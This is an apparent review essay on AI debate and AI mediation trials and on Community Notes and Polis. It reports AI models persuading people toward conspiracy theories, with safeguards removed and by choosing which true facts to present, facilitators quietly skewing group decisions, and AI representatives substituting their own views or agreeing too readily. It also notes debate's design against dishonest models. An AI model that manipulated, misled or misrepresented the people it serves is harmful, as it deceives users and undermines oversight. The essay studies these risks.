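A debater with a fixed side can't concede when it is wrong, so the judge must settle even disputes that the models could have settled themselves. If debaters are free to concede, one may do so when it is right, and the judge tends to accept the resulting agreement. Whether fixed or free sides work better depends on how well the judge can tell which side is right and whether the models give up wrong answers more often than right ones. In the earlier experiments, human judges' accuracy ranged from 57.6% on unfamiliar science to 88% on stories with checked quotations. With the invented rates used above, free sides would help the judges of the science questions and hurt the judges of the stories.

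Fixed sides seem safer if a model might be dishonest, because an honest opponent then always argues against it. For models that are honest but too agreeable, designers can make conceding harder. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) tested a rule that a model must name a ground for an answer before adopting it. After ordinary discussion, 5.0% of the models in an agreeing group gave no identifiable reasoning, and the rule cut this to 0.3%. A named ground can still be a bad one, but the judge can check it.

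An overseer could also keep the models' first answers and treat any agreement that followed a dispute as provisional. A fresh model could then defend the abandoned answer before the judge decides. Those questions would again take as much work as a debate, but the judge would again hear the case for the abandoned answer.

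## Trials of AI systems that mediate between people

A judge can decide a debate between AI models, but people in a dispute often have to keep living or working together. Researchers have tried six kinds of AI help for people in disputes, each suited to a different cause of stalling.

| What the AI does | Cause of stalling it addresses | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts common ground | Framing, when each side puts the question in its own terms | Disputed facts and clashing values |
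| Rewords messages or calms people | Hostile tone | Missing reasons and clashing aims |
| Manages the discussion | Disorganised talk | Unequal participation |
| Adds missing arguments | Missing reasons | Reasons that both sides know and one side rejects |
| Deliberates in a person's place | Lack of time | The people themselves still disagree |
| Argues with one person | A belief that evidence could correct | Clashing values, and any mistakes on the other side |

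None of the six makes a decision, so a dispute that stalls because nobody closes it, as many do on Wikipedia, would still need someone to close it.

### Drafting common ground

The best-known of these systems is the Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The participants never talked to each other. They worked in groups of about five, and spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

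1. Each person privately writes an opinion, with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The group ranks the leading drafts, and each person privately criticises the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those too.
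6. Everyone chooses between the best first statement and the best revised one.

Suppose the system drafts three statements for the library committee: scrap the fine, keep it but exempt poorer families, or suspend it for three months and count the late books. The second model predicts that Ines would rank them scrap, suspend, exempt; Tom would rank them exempt, suspend, scrap; and the chair would rank them suspend, exempt, scrap. Suspending the fine beats each of the other options by two votes to one, so the system picks it. The voting rule also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its support.

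To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The human mediators were amateurs, and this comparison left out the criticism stage, so it doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

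The criticism stage helped. Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. People might like a revision just because they had worked on it, so the researchers also had the system write some second statements without the criticisms. Groups ranked these below the statements that used the criticisms.

Groups also became less divided. Each group's score was the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's, so a group split three to two scored 20 and a unanimous one scored 100. The average score rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the gain is roughly equal to one such switch in every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of discussions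 and hadn't changed in 60%. They were asked right after the session, so the changes may have faded later, as changes in view did after the Dallas deliberative poll.

Groups that read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator did not become less divided, so exposure to other views alone doesn't explain why the mediated groups did. The result doesn't show whether mediation works better than ordinary conversation, because neither set of groups talked among themselves. In rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged by a similar amount. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator, human or AI, consult each person privately and draft a proposal.

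A system that seeks wide endorsement might ignore minorities. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by converting each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its position between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority in 20–26%.

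The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Discussion also had little effect in the New Haven deliberative poll on the question people had already argued about most.

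### What an endorsed statement settles

Ines, Tom and the chair might all sincerely endorse the statement "We want books back on time, and we want poorer families to feel welcome." But it doesn't include a decision about the fine, which would stay at 20 pence. Endorsing a statement resolves a dispute only if the statement includes an answer that people will act on.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, are similarly modest about what the machine achieves. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from what they believe. Common ground could be a kind of meta-agreement, such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y". In their view, the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise and vote on, and should not be binding policy.

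Tessler and colleagues also worry that maximising endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements. One remedy would be to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements ten at a time. People could inspect the statements at every stage. It would still be hard to check whether a statement for 1,000 people reflects what they wrote, but Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI critics or AI debate might help.

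The machine treats what people write as sincere. Tom could write that he wants a fine of 50 pence, hoping for a compromise of 20. Tessler and colleagues think repeated users might learn to manipulate the system, and they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the result had political consequences.

Some critics object to optimising for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that this may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't make consensus the aim of deliberation. It also finds that critics commonly say people must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. The criticism stage lets people contest a statement, but not the predictions used to select it. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the system's predictions of their preferences so that they can correct them.

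Another objection is that private mediation neglects the relationship between the disputants. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should enhance the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never interact have little chance to build trust, and that without trust, a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice. The lack of interaction matters more on a committee of three that will meet again next month than in a national consultation.

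### Calmer words and better deals

Other systems leave people talking to each other and try to improve the tone. In an early trial, published in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. A language model offered some of them more considerate ways to phrase a message before they sent it. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) note in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* that the suggestions improved the perceived quality of the conversations and "democratic reciprocity", or respect for opponents' right to their views. The suggestions did not change people's views on gun policy. The human-written messages in the experiments on receptive wording likewise made disagreement more pleasant without settling it.

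In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested whether a mediator who calms people also helps them reach a deal. In the study, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

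The average intensity of the seller's negative emotions fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator's messages. It didn't fall significantly after a human mediator's messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have intervened. A language model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings of anger and hardly at all with their ratings of fear or sadness.

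Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. The parties walked away without a deal in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With 50 to 59 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off in 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, a seller who cared most about the bad review could offer a refund in return for its removal. The AI mediator seemed to help the two sides find deals worth more in total when their priorities differed most, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's stated priorities, which people in real disputes might not reveal.

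This approach suits disputes over several things that the parties value differently. Ines and Tom are arguing about a single rule, so they have less to trade.

### Managing the discussion

A facilitator can also keep a group on track by summarising what people have said or asking questions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 879 people helped divide $7,200 in donations between nine charities. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to split a budget between three of the charities, and each member then privately proposed a split. The more closely a group agreed, the more its choices counted towards the final donations.

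In the larger experiment, each group held discussions with a facilitator that summarised, with one that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons, and with no facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but most groups had little room to improve, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. The rules may have helped raise scores by rewarding agreement directly, and strangers with little at stake can easily compromise.

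Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't support that claim. Having a facilitator hardly changed the imbalance in how often group members spoke, and people sent slightly fewer messages when one was present. In the smaller experiment, which compared three AI models, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100. Participants still preferred it to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote much less.

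The facilitators also changed how people divided the money. Compared with having no facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the problem-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Nobody had told either facilitator to favour a charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators often repeated an unusual proposal in their summaries, which made it seem more legitimate and gave the group a number to start from. If Tom mentioned a 50 pence fine in passing and a summary listed it as one of three options, 20 pence would seem moderate by comparison.

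The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it should be repeated. But participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI was influencing the result, so evaluating mediators by asking users whether they were satisfied could miss that influence.

### Adding missing arguments

People can also get stuck because nobody in the discussion has thought of a relevant reason. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi built a bot that compares a conversation with a list of arguments and introduces one that is missing. They tested it in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers surveyed 66 experts to prepare the list. The bot spoke two, five and eight minutes into each ten-minute discussion, beginning each time with "Have you considered".

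In the first experiment, groups without the bot mentioned 14.7 different arguments on average, and groups with it mentioned 16.2. In the second, groups without the bot averaged 15.4, and groups with it averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it. The bot worked best when it was labelled a "moderator", and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference. Since the count includes arguments that people took up from the bot, part of the increase may come from replies to its three suggestions.

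The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in most versions they rated the discussion as less representative of different views. The main measures didn't include whether anyone's position changed.

New reasons might well help in a fresh discussion, since replies with new content were more likely to persuade posters on ChangeMyView. They would probably help less in an old dispute, where each side knows the other's reasons and rejects them. Someone would also have to prepare the list, and few library committees could survey 66 experts to do so.

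### Sending an AI representative

The systems so far save the mediator's time, but people still have to read, write and return to the discussion. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions without asking the user, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank those that others propose. The site always displays the current winning statement, and a weekly email shows each user something their agent did that might misrepresent them. At the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

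Agents that wrote from their notes alone produced more uniform opinions than agents that first interviewed their user about the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 with notes alone and 0.649 with interviews, on a measure where 1 means the same content. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suggest that the models' default views were replacing their users' views. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who gave those interviews may differ from other users.

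Agents may also agree more readily than the people they represent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents, each given one person's starting belief, reached agreement more often than those people did. This is consistent with the experiments in which copies of a model conceded too easily.

If agents for Ines and Tom had settled on 10 pence overnight, they would have saved the two of them an evening. But neither would have heard the other's reasons or changed their mind, so the argument could have started again as soon as one of them read the email. Representatives seem better suited to questions on which people would otherwise have no say.

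### Persuading one side

Unlike a mediator, a persuader starts with an answer and tries to move one person towards it. Persuasion can end a dispute if one side is mistaken about a fact. It is also much easier to measure than mediation, and there is stronger evidence that AI can persuade than that it can mediate.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory by answering those reasons, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. *Science* later issued an expression of concern because the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers,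 and the reduction was still about 20%.

Facts seem to account for most of the effect of AI dialogues on belief in conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) cite experiments that varied the dialogues and found that relevant evidence mattered most. They then tested the dialogues within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025, when few facts were available. On a 100-point scale, belief was about seven points lower than after an unrelated conversation, and about six points lower than after reading a list of known facts.

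The evidence on later effects was mixed. Two months after the first Trump dialogues, participants were less likely than controls to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk dialogues, participants and controls had similar beliefs about a later attack on a church.

The same method can spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a 0–100 scale, in the first three of the paper's four experiments.

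| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued against the false theory than when it argued for it, although very large changes of belief were more common when it argued against it. People rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

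Telling the model to be truthful removed most of the harm, but the model could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present, as a dishonest debater can. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 substantially raised people's belief in a theory when told to argue for it. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory.

These results matter for mediation because a caucus mediator talks privately with each side. An AI mediator that favoured Ines could give Tom accurate information about reminder emails but never mention the libraries where fines had worked. Tom might still find the mediator helpful and fair. If he had both an AI mediator and an AI adviser, he would also need to know which one he was talking to, since only the adviser may properly take a side.

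Even honest persuasion leaves many arguments stalled. Correcting Tom's facts would not change his view that the fine is fair, or correct anything Ines has wrong.

### Disputants with a history

Nearly all the people in these trials were strangers who had not heard each other's arguments before, had no old grievances, and could leave after an hour. Hale and Gratch's sellers were playing a role, and their opponent was an AI. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) uses a conflict between roommates, which is a little closer to ordinary life, and has an AI prepare people for a session with a human mediator. But the conflict was a scenario, and the two studies, of 38 and 22 people, measured only how prepared participants felt straight afterwards. Trials with couples, colleagues or neighbours who have argued about the same thing for years seem to be very rare, if there are any.

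A long history of arguing could make AI mediation more useful, because people who have stopped listening to each other might accept a proposal from a machine that they would reject from their opponent. It could equally make mediation less useful, because they might have run out of new reasons and fair compromises long ago, or might distrust any statement the other side is willing to sign.

Researchers could test whether AI mediation helps end recurring arguments by recruiting pairs who report having one and randomly assigning each pair to an AI mediator, a human mediator, or no mediator. The main measure should be whether the same argument returns within six months, because two people can endorse a joint statement on the day and still resume the argument soon afterwards.

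## Rating and mapping tools in public use

Community Notes and Polis already collect the views of far more people than any trial of AI mediation has involved, and neither lets those people reply to one another. In Community Notes, volunteers rate short corrections to other people's posts on the social network X. In Polis, which governments and campaigners use for consultations, people vote on statements. Community Notes acts as a judge, because its formula determines whether a correction appears. Polis only shows where people agree and disagree.

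### How Community Notes chooses a note

A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a note about it. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. When Twitter, now X, launched the programme as Birdwatch in 2021, a note needed 84% helpful ratings, so a large enough group could push through any note it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

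rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a constant, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's position on an axis of division by the note's position on it. The program learns whatever axis best accounts for the differences in how people vote, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains. It is not told who is left-wing or right-wing. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that in practice the axis closely follows political ideology.

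A note appears under the post if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40. It is rated "not helpful" if the score is −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between stay undecided and are labelled "needs more ratings".

Suppose a post claims that libraries lose half their books when they drop fines. Note A cites figures showing otherwise. Note B cites the same figures and adds that fines punish the poor. Ninety of the raters oppose fines, like Ines, and have position +1. The other 10 support fines, like Tom, and have position −1. The constant is 0.3 and every rater's leniency is 0.

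| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from Ines's camp | 80% | 95% |
| Helpful ratings from Tom's camp | 80% | 25% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 88% |
| Note's position on the axis | 0 | 0.35 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Result | Appears | Undecided |

For note B, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.95 in Ines's camp and 0.3 + 0.30 − 0.35 = 0.25 in Tom's. Note B is more popular and would have passed the old rule, but much of its support comes from the axis. The size of each camp doesn't matter here, because a note's helpfulness depends on the midpoint between the two camps' averages. The real program also penalises large values, and penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as position, so it uses the axis to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it uses helpfulness.

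X still uses only one axis, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out. If a note divides people along another line, such as age, X doesn't correct for that division, and the larger group could get the note approved by outnumbering the other.

Twitter's researchers tested the formula in randomised experiments. Survey respondents who saw a note it had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than those who saw the post alone. An earlier survey found a reduction of 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule, but the researchers had used that survey to pick the formula, and picking a winner this way tends to overstate its effect. On Twitter itself, people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the annotated posts. So a note can influence onlookers even if its writer and the post's author never talk to each other.

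### Most notes never get a verdict

Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined the 1.6 million notes from the programme's first four years and found that 87.7% were undecided and only 8.3% were shown under a post. By comparison, about a third of Wikipedia's requests for comment went stale. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since anyone in the programme can write a note, but removing replies has not stopped disputes from ending without a decision.

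Some undecided notes have too few readers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, reports that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings a note in effect needs to appear. These resemble the Wikipedia discussions that no stranger wanted to close. The rest had enough ratings but not enough agreement across the axis. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) describes a filter that holds back a note whose support comes mostly from one side, even if most of its ratings are favourable.

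Notes that get a verdict usually get it within a day. Purnell, of the R Street Institute think tank, found that a human-written note took a median of 6.3 hours to get its verdict. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue told the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation, that the median delay was over 15 hours, counting from the original post. Mohammadi and colleagues give an average of 26 hours, and cite research in which a post had typically reached 80% of its audience before its note appeared. All these figures leave out the notes that never got a verdict.

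Notes about politics are less likely to appear. In Purnell's data, 5.7% of human-written notes about politics appeared, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. *Request a Note* (2025) likewise found that notes on political posts were rated less helpful and divided raters more. The most annotated post of the first four years was Donald Trump's police mugshot, with 90 notes, but none had appeared when Mohammadi and colleagues wrote. They suggest that when many notes compete, people rate the ones that suit their politics, so no note gets enough support from both camps.

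A favourable rating may not last either. The peer-reviewed study *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that had appeared and found that 30.2% later disappeared. The researchers estimated that the odds of disappearing were about 18% higher if the post was about politics and 31% lower if it was about science. After a note appeared, its ratings rose among people who usually agreed with its writer and fell among people who usually disagreed. Removing the opponents' later ratings raised the scores of the notes that disappeared most. This fits the researchers' view that partisan voting caused good notes to disappear, but removing critics' ratings would raise a bad note's score too.

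### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, while people still did all the rating. Purnell compared the results up to March 2026.

| | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number written | 392,451 | 31,464 |
| Appeared | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Verdict of "not helpful" | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Undecided | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.3 hours | 6.0 hours |

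The remaining notes were too recent to have a status. Even on politics, 15.8% of AI notes appeared, nearly three times the human rate. By June 2026, a single AI writer run by the Community Notes team was writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. Miller and colleagues report that the total number of human and AI notes appearing each day rose by 86% in about a year.

Part of this success comes from choosing the right posts. The team's AI writer predicts which posts are likely to end up with a successful note and skips most of the others. It discards drafts that another model predicts raters will dislike, and it may delete a published note after only three ratings. Even so, only 8–11% of the posts it wrote about in its main feeds ended up with one of its notes. A team that wants as many successful notes as possible has a reason to avoid the disputes on which the camps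 are furthest apart. The 86% rise therefore means that X displays many more corrections, but not that people who used to disagree about them now agree.

Li and Bakker compared their own AI writer's notes with human notes on the same posts, so that the choice of posts would not affect the results. A smaller share of the AI notes appeared, 13% compared with 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, so the human notes usually came first. When Li and Bakker used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

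In individual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Both sides liked the AI notes at least as much as the human ones, but their ratings were further apart on the AI notes than on the human ones.

### How Polis maps a disagreement

A council consulting on library fines could start a Polis conversation with a few statements, such as "Nobody should lose their library card over a small debt." Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a map, then divides them into two to five groups.

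The report highlights statements that divide the groups and statements with "group informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines as those with a high estimated chance of approval both inside and outside any given group. If 85% of one group and 80% of the other want more reminder emails, while 90% and 15% think fines are fair, the council learns that the groups agree about the emails and disagree about the fines. Polis can thus contribute to meta-agreement by showing people which question divides them.

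The map depends on the software as well as the votes. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations with a median of 332 participants. The software always sorts participants into at least two groups, so it finds a division even among people who barely differ. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

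The software is also more likely to show statements that earlier voters agreed with. A statement's weight depends on the square of (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2). If 30 people have all agreed with one statement and 30 have all disagreed with another, the first is (31 ÷ 1)² = 961 times as likely to come up next, other things being equal. A programming error turned this preference off from March 2025 to July 2026, so comparing conversations from before and during that period could show how much the preference matters.

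### Taiwan, and summaries by language models

Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers and officials set up after Taiwan's Sunflower protests of 2014. In 2015 it asked the public how to regulate Uber. Participants disagreed about the company itself but agreed across groups on points such as passenger insurance, and the government used the results when writing rules for app-based taxis. But the dispute resumed. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after the government raised its fines, returned within months using licensed rental cars, and clashed with the government again over new rules in 2019.

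By 2018, vTaiwan's organisers had counted 26 national issues and said that more than 80% had led to government action. That count doesn't show what the government would have done without the consultations. Officials were not required to follow the results, and they used vTaiwan much less after 2018.

vTaiwan also never relied on votes alone. In a later consultation on AI regulation, which *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes, Polis found five opinion groups. The organisers then used the statements that divided them to plan face-to-face discussions. They left out replies while they were looking for the disagreement and brought them back to discuss it.

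Language models can now summarise conversations that are too large for organisers to read. In 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort the ideas into topics and write a report. Readers can check such a report against the vote counts, which they can't do with a summary of an ordinary discussion. But the model must still choose which statements to mention. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary that used a method from voting theory than by Polis's own summary. This suggests that the selection matters, but the trial didn't test AI-written prose, so it doesn't show how well a language model would select statements.

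### Does removing replies help?

When a tool doesn't allow replies, two people can't fill a thread with the same argument until everyone else leaves. Nobody can win by outlasting the others, since each person gets one rating or vote. Voting takes so little effort that very large groups can take part. One Polis conversation, for the German movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 participants.

However, some of the bickering on X has moved into the notes themselves. Some contributors write notes only to object to other notes, often starting them with "NNN", for "note not needed". Mohammadi and colleagues' software sorted about 80,000 English notes into a topic dominated by such objections. People can also still reply to the original post, and the team cites a study in which anger in those replies rose by 13% after a note appeared.

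The most serious objection is that people who can't reply can't ask for reasons. Raters who reject a note on X can tick a box to say why. For human notes, the most common complaint was "missing key points", at 49%, but the writer doesn't learn from a tick which points are missing. For AI notes it was "note not needed", at 51%, and better sources won't satisfy someone who thinks the post needed no correction. X has begun to restore some of this exchange through collaborative notes, the subject of *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). These notes go through several versions, somewhat as the Habermas Machine revises its statements after criticism.

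Critics also worry about bland common ground, such as a statement that Ines and Tom could both endorse without settling the fine. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that agreement means more when people care about the issue. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with enough votes drew more agreement than disagreement, so a long list of shared views is weak evidence that a dispute is close to ending. Participants' statements drew disagreement in 17% of votes, compared with 29% for those the organisers wrote in advance. Organisers who want a conversation to reach the crux may therefore have to write a statement of it themselves. A note on X has less room to be bland because it must answer a particular post, but on divisive subjects there is usually no note.

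Manipulation is a problem mainly where the votes decide something. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note disappeared about a day later, but nobody can tell how many subscribers did as asked. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and another. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's defences against this, including software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together.

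X's rules may also encourage premature agreement. Since September 2022, contributors have gained or lost standing according to whether their ratings match a note's eventual verdict. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 1,202 contributors who were active before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers think people in the minority began to rate notes to match the verdict they expected. But the correlation would also fall if contributors had simply become less partisan, and the rule may not be the only cause, because Twitter also changed owners and made notes visible to all its American users in October 2022.

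### Live records and trials

Live records cover years of real disputes, including what happens after a decision. They show that nearly a third of successful notes later disappear, which an hour-long trial could not have shown. But researchers outside X can't assign posts to writers or raters to notes, so they have to correct for who arrived first and who chose to vote. In Li and Bakker's study, that correction reversed the result. X can randomise what people see, so the 25–34% drop in likes and reposts is better causal evidence than anything outsiders have drawn from the public data.

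Neither tool's records show whether anyone changed their mind. A rating of "helpful" doesn't show what the rater believed before reading the note. On Polis, half of all first visits last less than four minutes and only about 8.5% of participants are known to return, so most people leave a single set of votes with no later set to compare it with. An organiser could find out by letting a random half of the participants reply to one another and privately surveying everyone before the conversation, after it and some months later.
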